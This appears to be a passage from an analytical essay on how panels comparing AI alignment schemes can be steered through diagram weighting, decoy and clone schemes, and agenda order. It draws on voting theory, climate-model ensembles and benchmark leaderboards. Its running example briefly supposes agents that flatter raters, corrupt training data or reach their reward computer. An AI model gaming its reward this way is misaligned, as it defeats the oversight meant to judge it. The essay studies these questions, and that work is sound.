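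A choice of tasks can mislead without anyone intending it. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) looked for small sets of tasks that would rank agents in the same order as a full benchmark, at lower cost. One strategy used existing results to pick the most informative tasks. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.99 with the full ranking on the Terminal-Bench benchmark, but the correlation fell to 0.48 in the worst case on SciCode, because tasks that suited one group of agents did not suit the next. Picking tasks of medium difficulty was safer, with a worst case of 0.56. A set of diagrams tuned to reproduce experts' views of today's schemes could fail in the same way when new schemes arrive.

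These results apply only partly to a vote among diagrams. Oh's leaderboards rank models by average score, so one unusual dataset can dominate the result. When a forecasting leaderboard used squared errors, which magnify large mistakes, removing at most a fifth of the datasets reversed the order of 75% of model pairs. With absolute errors on the same models and datasets, the figure was 57%. A vote counts only how each diagram orders the schemes, so no diagram can dominate in this way, though with only five diagrams each vote still has a large effect on the result.

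Causal diagrams also differ from tasks because they are competing claims about the same facts, and some of them are wrong. Two sets of tasks may rightly produce different winners, because someone choosing a chemistry tutor and someone choosing a translator need different things.

### Equal votes or probability weights

The main objection to treating diagrams as voters is that they lack the equal standing that gives people equal votes whatever they believe. May's theorem supports majority rule only for someone who already wants to treat all voters alike, and there is no reason to treat a well-supported hypothesis and a far-fetched one alike. If the developers know that the system cannot reach the computer that calculates its reward, a diagram in which the system can reach it should have no vote.

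The obvious alternative is to weight each diagram by the probability that it is true. P's total is then

$$W(P) = \sum_{d\,:\,d \text{ ranks } P \text{ above } Q} \Pr(d),$$

and P wins if this exceeds Q's total. The probabilities must add up to one, so the diagrams have to be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility the panel takes seriously. Many lists of hypotheses fail this requirement. A system might be able to influence its raters and also reach its reward computer, in which case the panel needs a further diagram that includes both.

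Suppose the five diagrams meet the requirement and the panel first gives each a probability of 0.2. The table shows what happens to each of the proponent's moves. When the set of diagrams changes, the other probabilities keep their proportions and the total stays at one.

| Case | Total for P | Total for Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five diagrams at 0.2 each | 0.40 | 0.60 | Q |
| d1 split into three versions that share its 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Q |
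| d6 and d7 added at 0.05 each | 0.46 | 0.54 | Q |
| d4 and d5 dropped | 0.67 | 0.33 | P |
| d1 raised to 0.4, the others cut to 0.15 each | 0.55 | 0.45 | P |

Splitting d1 into three versions no longer helps, because each version gets a third of d1's original weight. Adding diagrams helps only if the panel gives the new ones a combined probability of more than one sixth. Dropping d4 and d5 still works, but the proponent now has to claim openly that neither has any chance of being true.

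The last row shows that the discretion now lies in assigning the probabilities. P wins if d1's probability exceeds one third and the other four share the rest equally. Reasonable people could easily disagree about whether a hypothesis about future AI systems deserves a probability of 0.2 or 0.35, and P's proponent needs only to persuade others of the higher figure.

Splitting a diagram can also affect the result again when a panel assigns the probabilities. If its members judge d1a, d1b and d1c separately, they may find each plausible enough to give it 0.15. With 0.2 for each of the other four diagrams, the probabilities add up to 1.25. After the analyst scales them down to sum to one, P's total is 0.52 and P wins. The panel can avoid this by giving d1 a probability first and then dividing it among the versions, but this again depends on someone noticing that they are one hypothesis.

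Even if the probabilities are correct, the totals show only how likely each scheme is to be the better one, not how much better it is. Knutti (2010), in *The end of model democracy?*, an editorial on combining climate models, compares the problem to deciding whether to put up a tent for a garden party. If rain would do a lot of damage and the tent is easy to put up, putting it up can be sensible even when rain is unlikely. Similarly, a panel might reject a scheme that is slightly better under the likely diagrams and disastrous under an unlikely one, but rankings alone would not justify this.

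### When agreement is independent evidence

In Knutti's example, a host has read one newspaper's weather forecast and wonders whether to read two more. The extra forecasts would add little, because all newspaper forecasts come from a few numerical models. A neighbouring farmer's opinion might add more, even if the farmer is less reliable, because it has a different basis.

Statisticians have a simple formula for this loss of information. Suppose n estimates are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as precise as the average of

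$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. If ρ is zero, all n count in full. If ρ is one, they count as a single estimate. A small correlation is enough to do real damage when n is large: at ρ = 0.17, 25 estimates are worth about five.

The formula is only an analogy, because diagrams are hypotheses rather than measurements, but the same reasoning applies to the confidence a panel takes from agreement among diagrams. Suppose three diagrams favour Q, one because the agent could flatter its raters, one because it could corrupt its training data, and one because it could reach its reward computer. Evidence that raters resist flattery would remove one reason to prefer Q and leave two. If all three diagrams relied on flattery, the same evidence would remove every reason, so their agreement would support Q little more than a single diagram would.

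### Climate models that share code

Climate scientists have faced this problem with real models for about two decades. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) collects projections from modelling centres around the world. Its organisers accept any model that follows the simulation rules, so the collection is not a designed sample. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) relied heavily on simple averages of these models' projections in its fourth assessment report. Giving each model one vote is called "model democracy", a phrase Knutti traces to a remark by Vladimir Kattsov at an IPCC meeting in 2006.

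The third phase of the project, CMIP3, had about 25 models, but Knutti reports research suggesting that they behaved like only five to ten independent ones. Several institutions had submitted two or three models that shared code, input data and developers. Since such models also share errors, Knutti warns that a result can be perfectly robust across them and still wrong.

Shared ancestry among climate models became more common between CMIP5 and CMIP6. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson traced the code of 167 models in *Climate Model Code Genealogy* (2023). According to a summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), the three largest families made up 52% of the models in CMIP5 and about 70% in CMIP6. Kuma and colleagues then gave the oldest models equal weight and divided each one's weight among its descendants, much as the versions of d1 share a probability. This lowered the average climate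 sensitivity (a measure of how much the world warms when carbon dioxide doubles) by about 0.25°C in CMIP6 but made almost no difference in CMIP5.

Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread (ClimSIPS) for regional applications*, tried a simpler rule that counted each family of models once. They grouped models by how similar their simulated temperature and air pressure were, then drew one model at random from each family, 10,000 times. This reduced 37 named models in CMIP6 to 19 in each draw. The median climate sensitivity fell from 3.87°C to 3.44°C because several families of similar models had high values. The top of the range barely changed because at least two models with very high sensitivity belonged to no family and so stayed in every draw.

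Both results show that duplicates can shift an answer by a meaningful amount, but also that models sharing code do not always act as duplicates. The two largest families in CMIP6, with 17 and 14 models, had climate sensitivities spread widely around the overall average, so reducing their weight changed little. Six models descended from one built by Britain's Hadley Centre were much more alike, with above-average sensitivity. A reviewer of alignment comparisons should therefore look first for groups of related diagrams that all favour the same scheme.

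### What happens to a duplicate

Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence*, tested a weighting method by adding duplicates on purpose. The method gives model i the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-(D_i/\sigma_D)^2}}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{-(S_{ij}/\sigma_S)^2}}.$$

D_i is the model's distance from observations of the past climate, so the numerator is larger for more accurate models. S_ij is its distance from another model j, so the denominator grows with each close relative. The constants σ_D and σ_S set how small a distance counts as close. An exact copy has a distance of zero and adds one to the denominator, which halves the original's weight. The original and the copy then have the same combined weight as the original had alone.

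Climate centres often run the same model several times from slightly different starting conditions. Brunner and colleagues treated one such run as a new model in a weighting method that measures similarity between models. When they did this with MIROC6, which has no closely related models, its weight fell by almost half and no other model lost any. When they did it with MPI-ESM1-2-HR, which has many, its weight fell by only about 20%, and several other models lost weight too. Most of these share components with MPI-ESM1-2-HR, but the method also reduced the weight of one that had no obvious connection to it.

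Near-copies can still gain something. Suppose every diagram in the running example is equally credible, and the only similar ones are the three versions of d1. Write s for the similarity between any two versions, from zero for unrelated diagrams to one for exact copies. Brunner and colleagues' denominator gives the three versions a combined weight of

$$\frac{3}{1 + 2s},$$

which is the formula for effective estimates again, with similarity in place of correlation. At s = 0.8, d1 counts for 1.15 votes and Q still wins easily. P needs d1 to count for more than two votes, which three versions can achieve only if s is below 0.25. Seven versions would be enough at s = 0.4, but at 0.5 or above no number of versions would do it. The proponent's best argument is therefore that the versions differ in important ways, which a reviewer can test by asking why they all produce the same ranking.

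### How much judgment the weights contain

Brunner and colleagues' full method reduced the average warming projected for the end of the century under high emissions from 4.1°C to 3.7°C. Most of that change came from the weights for accuracy, which lowered the influence of models with high warming, rather than from the correction for duplicates. The most accurate model had about four times the influence it would have had in a simple average, and the three least accurate had less than a twentieth.

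Climate scientists can test such weights. Brunner and colleagues treated each of 27 older models in turn as if it were the real climate, set the weights from that model's past, and checked the weighted projection against its future. The weights typically improved the projection by 12% to 22%, but made it worse in about 15% of cases. No similar test exists for probabilities assigned to diagrams of advanced AI, because no one has a set of comparable worlds with known outcomes.

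Even with good data, someone has to decide what accuracy means. Knutti notes that a climate model can be scored in infinitely many ways, and that a model that simulates the Indian monsoon well may predict Arctic sea ice poorly. He suggests that removing a few clearly implausible models may be less controversial than agreeing on the best. For diagrams, that would mean excluding those that contradict known facts about the system and being cautious about small differences in probability among the rest.

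Climate researchers still differ on whether to weight models. The IPCC began to weight them against other evidence in its sixth assessment report, and the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather told Climate Foresight, in *The "hot model" problem*, that it had "sort of killed model democracy". But Katzenberger, Perez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2025) report in *Developing Guidelines for Working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* that most studies still use simple averages, and that there is no agreed definition of independence between models. They also warn that weighting can reinforce mainstream models for the wrong reasons and penalise outliers that contain useful information. A panel that gives an unpopular hypothesis about AI a very low probability runs the same risk.

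### Merging the diagrams that favour a rival

A correction for duplicates gives the proponent another way to steer the comparison. In the running example, suppose d3 is the hypothesis that an agent can flatter its raters, d4 that it can corrupt its training data, and d5 that it can reach the computer that calculates its reward. P's proponent could describe all three as one family, ways of gaming the reward, and ask that each family get one vote. P would then win by two votes to one.

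Merrifield and colleagues similarly had to decide where one family of models ends and another begins. They grouped models only if the typical distance within the group was below 0.56, a threshold they chose partly to avoid putting most of CMIP6 into one large family. They call the threshold subjective, and they checked the resulting families against published descriptions of the models. A panel has less to check against, because diagrams don't produce simulated temperatures that can be compared.

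Using the rankings themselves to measure similarity would be a mistake. With only two schemes, every diagram that favours Q gives the same ranking, so d3, d4 and d5 would always look like duplicates. Merrifield and colleagues describe a related worry about early versions of the climate method, which used the same data to judge both accuracy and independence. As models came closer to the truth, the method could have treated their valid agreement as copying. Later versions use separate data for the two judgments.

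Diagrams are better compared by the assumptions behind them. One test is whether a single discovery would refute every diagram in the proposed family. Evidence against d1's central hypothesis would refute d1a, d1b and d1c, so they should share one vote. Proof that an agent cannot reach its reward computer would refute d5 but not d3 or d4, so P's proponent has no good reason to merge all three.

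## Choosing which rival schemes enter

Suppose the panel has settled the diagrams and their votes, and Q still beats P by three to two. P's proponent can now try to change the agenda, the set of schemes being compared. Adding more schemes or including a poor version of Q would be easier to defend than leaving Q out, which would be too obvious.

### A decoy that nobody would choose

Let D be a copy of P with one safeguard removed, so that it is slightly worse than P under every diagram. Nobody would choose D when P is available. The proponent asks the panel to include it for completeness, and the profile becomes:

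| Diagrams | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1, d2 | P | D | Q |
| d3, d4, d5 | Q | P | D |

Under the Borda count, P gets two points from each of d1 and d2 and one from each of the other three diagrams, for a total of 7. Q gets two points from each of those three diagrams, for a total of 6, and D gets 2. P wins, although Q still beats both P and D under three of the five diagrams. Adding D gives P an extra point in all five diagrams but gives Q an extra point in only three.

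The same arithmetic shows how many decoys a proponent needs. Suppose a diagrams favour P and b favour Q. P's proponent adds k decoys that every diagram ranks just below P, and Q's supporters add m that every diagram ranks just below Q. P's Borda total minus Q's is then

$$a(k+1) - b(m+1).$$

If Q's supporters add no decoys, P needs one decoy to win when the diagrams split three to two against it, and four when they split four to one. If every diagram favours Q, no number of decoys will help P. Q's supporters can also add decoys. In the running example, adding one puts Q ahead again by 11 points to 9, and P's proponent then needs three decoys instead of one. The result may therefore depend on which side is willing to write up more variants.

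A decoy's effect depends on where it ranks. If D came last under every diagram, P and Q would each gain one point per diagram, and Q would win by 8 to 7. For P to win, D must beat Q in the diagrams that favour P, which a near copy of P will usually do.

### Splitting the rival's first places

Adding versions of Q helps Q under the Borda count, but it can hurt Q under plurality, the rule that picks the scheme ranked first by the most diagrams. Q starts with three first places, from d3 (flattered raters), d4 (corrupted training data) and d5 (the reward computer), and P starts with two. P's proponent then proposes two variants of Q: Q2, with extra protection against flattery, and Q3, with extra protection for the data. Now d3 ranks Q2 first, d4 ranks Q3 first and d5 still ranks Q first. P wins with two first places against one for each version of Q, even though d3, d4 and d5 all rank every version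 of Q above P.

This move looks constructive, because the proponent seems to be improving a rival's scheme. Q's supporters might even have proposed the variants themselves.

Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2014), in *Cloning in Elections*, retell a story from Nicolaus Tideman, who first studied cloning formally in 1987. When he was 12, Tideman ran for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, expecting the two girls to split the same supporters. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

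Clones are candidates that every voter ranks next to each other, though voters may order them differently. By this definition, D is a clone of P, and Q2 and Q3 are clones of Q. Whoever adds clones usually can't control how voters order them, so Elkind and colleagues measure a cloning plan by the probability that it succeeds when each voter orders the clones at random. They count a tie for first place as a success.

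That measure shows why the proponent made D worse than P. If D were exactly as good, and each diagram were equally likely to rank either above the other, P or D would have only a 1/16 chance of beating Q outright under the Borda count, and a 5/16 chance of tying with it. Removing a safeguard from D ranks P above D in all five diagrams, so the plan is certain to work. Splitting Q's first places needs less care. If d3, d4 and d5 each picked their favourite version of Q at random, P would have a 2/9 chance of winning outright and a 2/3 chance of tying.

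Elkind and colleagues point out that a campaign manager can predict the effect of adding a clone better than the effect of adding a new candidate, whose place in the voters' rankings is unknown. They accept that recruiting a lookalike politician may be difficult, but they also describe software agents that vote on joint plans and can easily produce minor variations of a plan. An alignment scheme is more like a plan than a politician, since anyone can describe a variant in a paragraph.

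In another of their examples, cloning helps the cloned candidate. A website asks consumers to name their two favourite cameras. Sixty per cent prefer Sony to Nikon and Nikon to Kodak, and the rest have the opposite order. With one model from each brand, everybody votes for Nikon and it wins. If Sony enters two similar models, its supporters vote for both, and a Sony camera wins.

The effect of a clone therefore depends on the aggregation rule. In the running example the winners are:

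| Schemes compared | Plurality | Borda count | Pairwise majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q | Q | Q | Q |
| P, Q, D | Q | P | Q |
| P, Q, Q2, Q3 | P | A version of Q | A version of Q |

A reviewer who notices near copies on the list can't tell which scheme they help without knowing the rule. Pairwise majority resists both moves here, but it can fail to produce a winner, and then the order of comparison may decide the result. Some other rules are designed to ignore near copies.

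### Where variants come from

Nine of the 11 proposals that Hubinger compared in 2020 pair a way of training a system with a way of checking it. The list contains eight ways of training, such as debate and recursive reward modeling, and three ways of checking. These make 24 pairings possible, so anyone could assemble 15 more proposals. Some of these might make little sense, but a proponent needs only one or two to steer the comparison.

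A list of schemes compiled in good faith may still contain near-duplicates. Two of Hubinger's proposals use the same form of amplification and differ only in how they check the model. In one, a human with access to the model periodically inspects it for deception or other dangerous behaviour. In the other, the model also trains on the results of these inspections. Hubinger expects both to do equally well on outer alignment, his criterion for the training objective. A comparison whose diagrams all tested only the training objective would tie the two proposals or rank them next to each other.

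The scope of a list also affects the comparison. Hubinger included only proposals for building advanced AI directly through machine learning, and left out other ways of reducing the danger, such as a global agreement not to build such systems. That limit suited a technical survey, but a panel deciding what to fund might want to compare a scheme with not building the system.

### Arrow's theorem

One might hope to find a rule that no change of agenda could upset. Kenneth Arrow published a theorem in 1951 that limits this hope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the modern version, which concerns rules that turn a profile into one overall result. With diagrams as the voters, its five conditions are:

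- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings, including rankings with ties.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every diagram ranks x strictly above y, the result does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single diagram whose strict preferences the result always follows, whatever the other diagrams' rankings.
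- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two schemes depends only on how the diagrams order those two.

To state independence exactly, write R and R* for two profiles of the same schemes, f for the rule, and a bar followed by {x, y} for the part of a ranking or profile that concerns only x and y. For all schemes x and y and all profiles R and R*,

$$R|_{\{x,y\}} = R^*|_{\{x,y\}} \;\Rightarrow\; f(R)|_{\{x,y\}} = f(R^*)|_{\{x,y\}}.$$

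By Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all five conditions if there are more than two schemes and a finite number of diagrams. The Borda count fails independence. Pairwise majority meets it but fails social ordering, because it can rank x above y, y above z and z above x.

The theorem shows that each rule breaks some condition for at least one profile. The rule may break none for the profile a panel actually has, so the theorem does not imply that every comparison is open to abuse.

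### Changed rankings and changed lists

Independence concerns a fixed list of schemes whose rankings change. It is easy to confuse with a promise that new schemes will not disturb the order of the old ones. Suppose P, Q and D are all on the list from the start, and the analyst discovers a flaw in D that moves it below Q in d1 and d2. P's Borda total stays at 7, while Q's rises from 6 to 8. This violates independence, because the overall order of P and Q has reversed even though no diagram has changed its order of the two.

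Adding D to a list that contained only P and Q is a different case, which Arrow's framework does not directly describe because it fixes the list before the rankings are known. Here, a rule is stable if adding or removing other schemes never changes how it orders two schemes, as long as their order under each diagram stays the same.

Arrow may have contributed to the confusion. He defended independence with the example of a candidate who dies after the voters have cast their ballots, and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on preferences about the dead candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is natural to imagine that only the set of available candidates changes in this story, and that everyone's preferences stay the same. Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had mistaken his condition for another one, while Georges Bordes and Tideman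 defended a contrary view in 1991.

A stable rule must satisfy independence. Suppose two profiles of P, Q and D differ only in where the diagrams rank D. Deleting D makes the profiles identical, so the rule then orders P and Q the same way in both. Because the rule is stable, deleting D didn't change its order of P and Q, so it must have ordered them the same way in both original profiles. By Arrow's theorem, a stable rule for more than two schemes must therefore break one of the other four conditions.

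A rule can satisfy independence and still fail to resist decoys. For example, a panel could use pairwise majority when there are two schemes and follow d1 when there are more. This procedure satisfies independence on every fixed list. But Q wins when the list contains only P and Q. When D is added, the panel follows d1 and P wins. If a proponent says that a rule satisfies independence, the panel therefore also needs to know that the rule works the same way for lists of every length.

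### Objections to the theorem's use here

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's theorem does not apply when the "voters" are moral criteria. A criterion, unlike a person, can rank a given set of options in only one way, so it makes no sense to demand a rule that handles every combination of rankings. One could make the same argument about causal diagrams, since a complete diagram with a clear standard of success gives one correct ranking of a fixed set of schemes.

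However, Arrow's reason for the demand still applies. He assumed that people choose the rule before they know the rankings. A panel that wants to avoid steering should do the same, because anyone who already knows the rankings can pick a rule that gives the result they want. Analysts also make mistakes when they derive rankings, so the rule has to work on incorrect profiles too. In any case, the decoy's effect doesn't depend on a theorem, since it occurred with a single, quite ordinary profile.

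Independence is also open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Gerry Mackie that uses the 2000 US election, in which George W. Bush, Al Gore and Ralph Nader stood. Independence requires the social ranking of Bush and Gore to ignore what voters thought of Nader, even though he was on the ballot and relevant in the ordinary sense. A defender of the Borda count could say something similar about D. Since d1 ranks a scheme between P and Q and d3 does not, perhaps P beats Q by more under d1 than Q beats P under d3.

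That inference isn't reasonable here, because the proponent designed D to lie between P and Q. D could be only trivially worse than P, so its position is no evidence of how far apart P and Q are. The inference would be reasonable if someone had picked the schemes without regard to the result.

### Entering or withdrawing to change the winner

A losing candidate can sometimes change the result of an election by withdrawing. Elkind and colleagues credit Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton with the term "strategic candidacy" for standing or withdrawing to influence the result.

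A small example shows why the problem is hard to avoid. Suppose three diagrams rank three schemes as follows:

| Diagram | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | P | Q | R |
| e2 | Q | R | P |
| e3 | R | P | Q |

Suppose P beats Q by two diagrams to one, Q beats R, and R beats P, and the panel uses majority rule whenever only two schemes remain. If its rule for three schemes picks P, Q's proponent can withdraw Q, leaving R to beat P. Q's proponent gains if they prefer R to P. If the rule picks Q or R instead, the proponent of one of the losing schemes can change the winner in the same way.

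In 2001 Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton proved a general version for elections with at least three candidates, none of whom votes. It covers any procedure that picks one winner from every possible set of candidates and always elects a candidate whom every voter ranks first among those standing. Unless such a procedure lets a single voter decide, some preferences allow a losing candidate to change the winner by withdrawing.

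The theorem guarantees that such a case exists, not that it is common. Unlike a politician who withdraws from an election, a published scheme remains available, so the panel can keep Q in the comparison whatever its proponent wants. Entry is harder to control, because a panel that refuses new schemes may shut out a good one.

### Win rates on benchmark leaderboards

Benchmark designers face the same problem when they rank models by mean win rate, the share of rival models that a model beats, averaged over tasks. Gordienko and colleagues note that when there are no ties, this ranking is the same as the Borda count's. Adding a weak model that nobody would use can therefore change the order of two strong ones.

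HELM, a set of language model leaderboards from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), originally ranked models by mean win rate. By late 2025 its newer leaderboards ranked them by mean score instead, as in Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025). (HELM has been in maintenance mode since June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.) A model's mean score, unlike its mean win rate, does not depend on which other models are on the list.

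The difference shows up in real scores. The HELM Long Context leaderboard, which Stanford CRFM published in September 2025, tested models on five tasks with very long inputs. GPT-4.1 mini scored higher than Palmyra X5 on three of the five, so it has the higher win rate if those two are the only models. Adding GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout gives these numbers of wins:

| Model | Against the other of the pair | Against GPT-4.1 | Against Llama 4 Scout | Total out of 15 |
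|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Palmyra X5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Palmyra X5 now ranks above GPT-4.1 mini, although neither model's scores have changed. It also leads, by 33.5 wins to 32.5, if we include all 11 models on the leaderboard and count a tie as half a win. GPT-4.1 mini has the higher mean score in every case, 0.530 to 0.525.

Switching to mean scores removes the decoy problem but makes it easier to game the ranking by training a model on some of a benchmark's subjects. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many of the 57 subjects in the MMLU test a developer would have to train on to take first place. The median was 44.5 under mean win rate but only 16 under mean score. A panel comparing alignment schemes may be unable to switch, because a diagram that yields only an order has no scores to average.

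Gordienko and colleagues also cite Zhang and Hardt (2024), who used Arrow's theorem to illustrate a trade-off between diversity and sensitivity in benchmarks with many tasks. A benchmark is diverse if its tasks rank the models differently, and sensitive if irrelevant changes can alter the overall ranking. The decoy formula shows a simple case of this trade-off. If all five diagrams favour Q, no number of decoys can make P win. If they split four to one in Q's favour, P needs four decoys to win, and if they split three to two, P needs only one. A panel has good reason to include diagrams that disagree, but a closer split makes it easier for decoys to change the winner.

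### Testing many versions and entering the best

A proponent can also benefit from schemes that never appear on the list. Suppose P's proponent prepares ten versions of P, privately works out how each would fare, and enters only the one that does best. Some of its advantage may be real, but some will be luck if the rankings depend on judgments that vary between analysts. If each version independently had a 20% chance of winning a third diagram through a generous judgment, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of the ten would do so.

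In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. The researchers found 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, ten from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories.

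Selection raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score contains some random error, and the highest of several scores is likely to have a favourable one. In symbols, if the measured scores of N similar versions are β̂₁ to β̂_N, then

$$E[\max(\hat\beta_1, \ldots, \hat\beta_N)] > E[\hat\beta_k]$$

for each version k, provided that N is at least two and the scores vary.

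To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the Arena. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points or more, so a 17-point gap between identical copies is unsurprising, and a company that can discard the lower score benefits from this error.

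These experiments are small, and the simulations are less helpful because the paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this. But the argument about selection does not depend on the exact size of the gain.

Trying several versions is a normal part of development, and Singh and colleagues accept that there are valid reasons for private testing. If one version of P really is safer than the others, its proponent should enter it. But the panel cannot tell whether that version is safer or just did well by luck without knowing how many versions the proponent tried.

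The Arena also removed models. Singh and colleagues found that it had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models without announcing it, while its official list of retired models contained only 47. Most of the 205 were open models, whose weights anyone can download. The Arena rates each model by its matches against others, including indirect comparisons through shared opponents, so removing models can make the remaining ratings less reliable.

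### A weak version of the rival

Even if a comparison includes only one version of each scheme and no decoys, a proponent may be able to choose which version of the rival to include. Drug companies make a similar choice when they pay for trials comparing their own drug with a competitor's.

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) covers 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. Drug companies had sponsored 33 of them. Two physicians read the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials, with the drugs' names and doses hidden, and judged which drug each abstract favoured. They judged that 27 of the 30 (90%) favoured the sponsor's drug. The proportion was similar among peer-reviewed publications (19 of 21).

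Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had paid for them. Companies may sponsor trials that they expect their drug to win, and a better drug would win fairly, but this cannot fully explain the sponsors' success.

Heres and colleagues looked for explanations in the trial designs, and the clearest examples concern doses. Evidence from the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more side effects with no extra benefit. Trials sponsored by its manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg, or less in elderly patients. Competitors' trials consistently used higher doses, and some allowed up to 12 mg. Several trials of olanzapine limited it to 15 mg a day, which ruled out its most effective dose of 20 mg.

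The choice of patients may also have favored the newer drugs. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when companies began comparing newer drugs with it, and reports rarely stated whether the trials excluded patients who had already failed to respond to it. Including such patients would make risperidone look worse. Some trials also used a lenient statistical standard, aiming to show only that a drug was not much worse than its competitor. In a few of them, just over 60% of the competitor's effect was enough.

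Some papers also described favourable results in detail and mentioned unfavourable ones briefly or not at all. *Comparing Antipsychotic Efficacy*, a letter responding to the study, describes a trial sponsored by olanzapine's manufacturer. Olanzapine and risperidone did not differ on 21 of 25 measures of efficacy, but the trial's abstract emphasised olanzapine's greater efficacy.

Heres and colleagues call their explanations speculative. They had no proof that any of these choices changed a result, they considered most of the biases subtle, and they did not accuse the sponsors of trying to mislead. They also found that sponsored trials often used better methods than independent trials, and that some independent trials were too small to detect a difference between the drugs. The link between sponsor and result is well supported in this sample, but its causes are less certain.

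Alignment schemes have an equivalent of a dose. The quality of debate depends on the judge's training, the length of the arguments and the time allowed for a decision. The quality of reward modeling depends on how many people give feedback and how carefully. P's proponent could compare a well-funded version of P with a version of Q that relies on hurried, untrained raters, and still describe both schemes accurately. If that version of Q loses to P under d3, P wins by three diagrams to two. A better aggregation rule cannot correct this, because the stronger version of Q was never compared. Q's supporters are the most likely to notice, which is one argument for letting them nominate the version that competes.

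## Choosing the order of pairwise votes

A panel with a long list of schemes may prefer to compare them two at a time, dropping the loser and comparing the winner with the next scheme. For Hubinger's 11 proposals, this takes 10 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 55. Political scientists call this method the amendment procedure, because the US Congress and several parliaments vote on bills and amendments this way. It requires someone to choose the order in which the schemes are compared.

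Suppose a third scheme, R, joins the running example. (P's proponent may have proposed it for this purpose, or it may simply be well known.) R copes best if the agent can flatter its raters, but worst if the agent can corrupt its training data or reach its reward computer. The profile becomes:

| Diagrams | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1, d2 | P | R | Q |
| d3 | R | Q | P |
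| d4, d5 | Q | P | R |

Q still beats P by three diagrams to two, R beats Q by three to two, and P beats R by four to one. Each scheme beats one rival and loses to the other, so the votes form a majority cycle with no Condorcet winner. This can happen even though each diagram's ranking is consistent, because a different group of diagrams forms the majority in each vote.

The panel can compare the three schemes in three orders:

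| First comparison | Second comparison | Overall winner |
|---|---|---|
| P against Q: Q wins | Q against R: R wins | R |
| P against R: P wins | P against Q: Q wins | Q |
| Q against R: R wins | R against P: P wins | P |

The scheme left out of the first comparison always wins. P's proponent therefore wants the panel to start with Q and R, and can argue that the panel should find the best alternative to P before comparing P with it. P then wins the last vote by four to one, which looks decisive, but the panel never compares P with Q, the only comparison P would lose.

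A neutral-sounding convention can have the same effect. Parliaments in the Anglo-American tradition normally vote on the status quo last, so if P is the scheme already in use, P wins under their voting order.

### Which schemes the chair can make win

Sincere voters back the option they prefer in each pair. *Graph-Theoretical Approaches to the Theory of Voting* (Miller, 1977) shows that when everyone votes this way, a chair who chooses the order can make an option win if and only if it belongs to the top cycle, the smallest set of options that each beat every option outside the set. A Condorcet winner is the top cycle's only member. Without one, and with no ties, the top cycle has at least three members.

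*Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) shows that a winning order is easy to find. If no pair ties, the members of a top cycle with three or more options form a loop in which each beats the next. The chair starts with any options outside the top cycle, then goes backwards round the loop and finishes with the favourite, so that each option from the loop beats the previous winner. In the running example, P beats R, R beats Q and Q beats P, so the order Q, R, P elects P.

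The chair can even get the panel to adopt a scheme that every diagram ranks below the same alternative. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) gives an example of a top cycle that contains such an option. The same thing happens here if the panel admits D, the copy of P with one safeguard removed, and all five diagrams rank it just below P. The chair starts with P against Q, which Q wins. R then beats Q, and D beats R by four to one, so the panel adopts D.

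Voters who look ahead can prevent this. Suppose each diagram has an advocate on the panel, and the chair announces that P will face Q and the winner will face R. The advocates for d4 and d5 like Q best, but they can see that Q would lose to R, their last choice, and that P would beat R. So they vote for P in the first round, and P wins overall instead of R.

In *Sophisticated Voting Outcomes and Agenda Control*, Banks (1985) identified the options that can win when all voters reason like this. He defined a chain as a set of options that pairwise majority votes rank without cycles. A chain is maximal if adding any other option would create a cycle. The chair can make an option win if and only if it ranks first in a maximal chain.

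In the running example with three schemes, each pair is a maximal chain, so each scheme can still win, but under a different order than before. P now wins if R enters last, Q wins if P enters last, and R wins if Q enters last. D cannot win when it joins the list, because P can be added above D in any chain that D heads.

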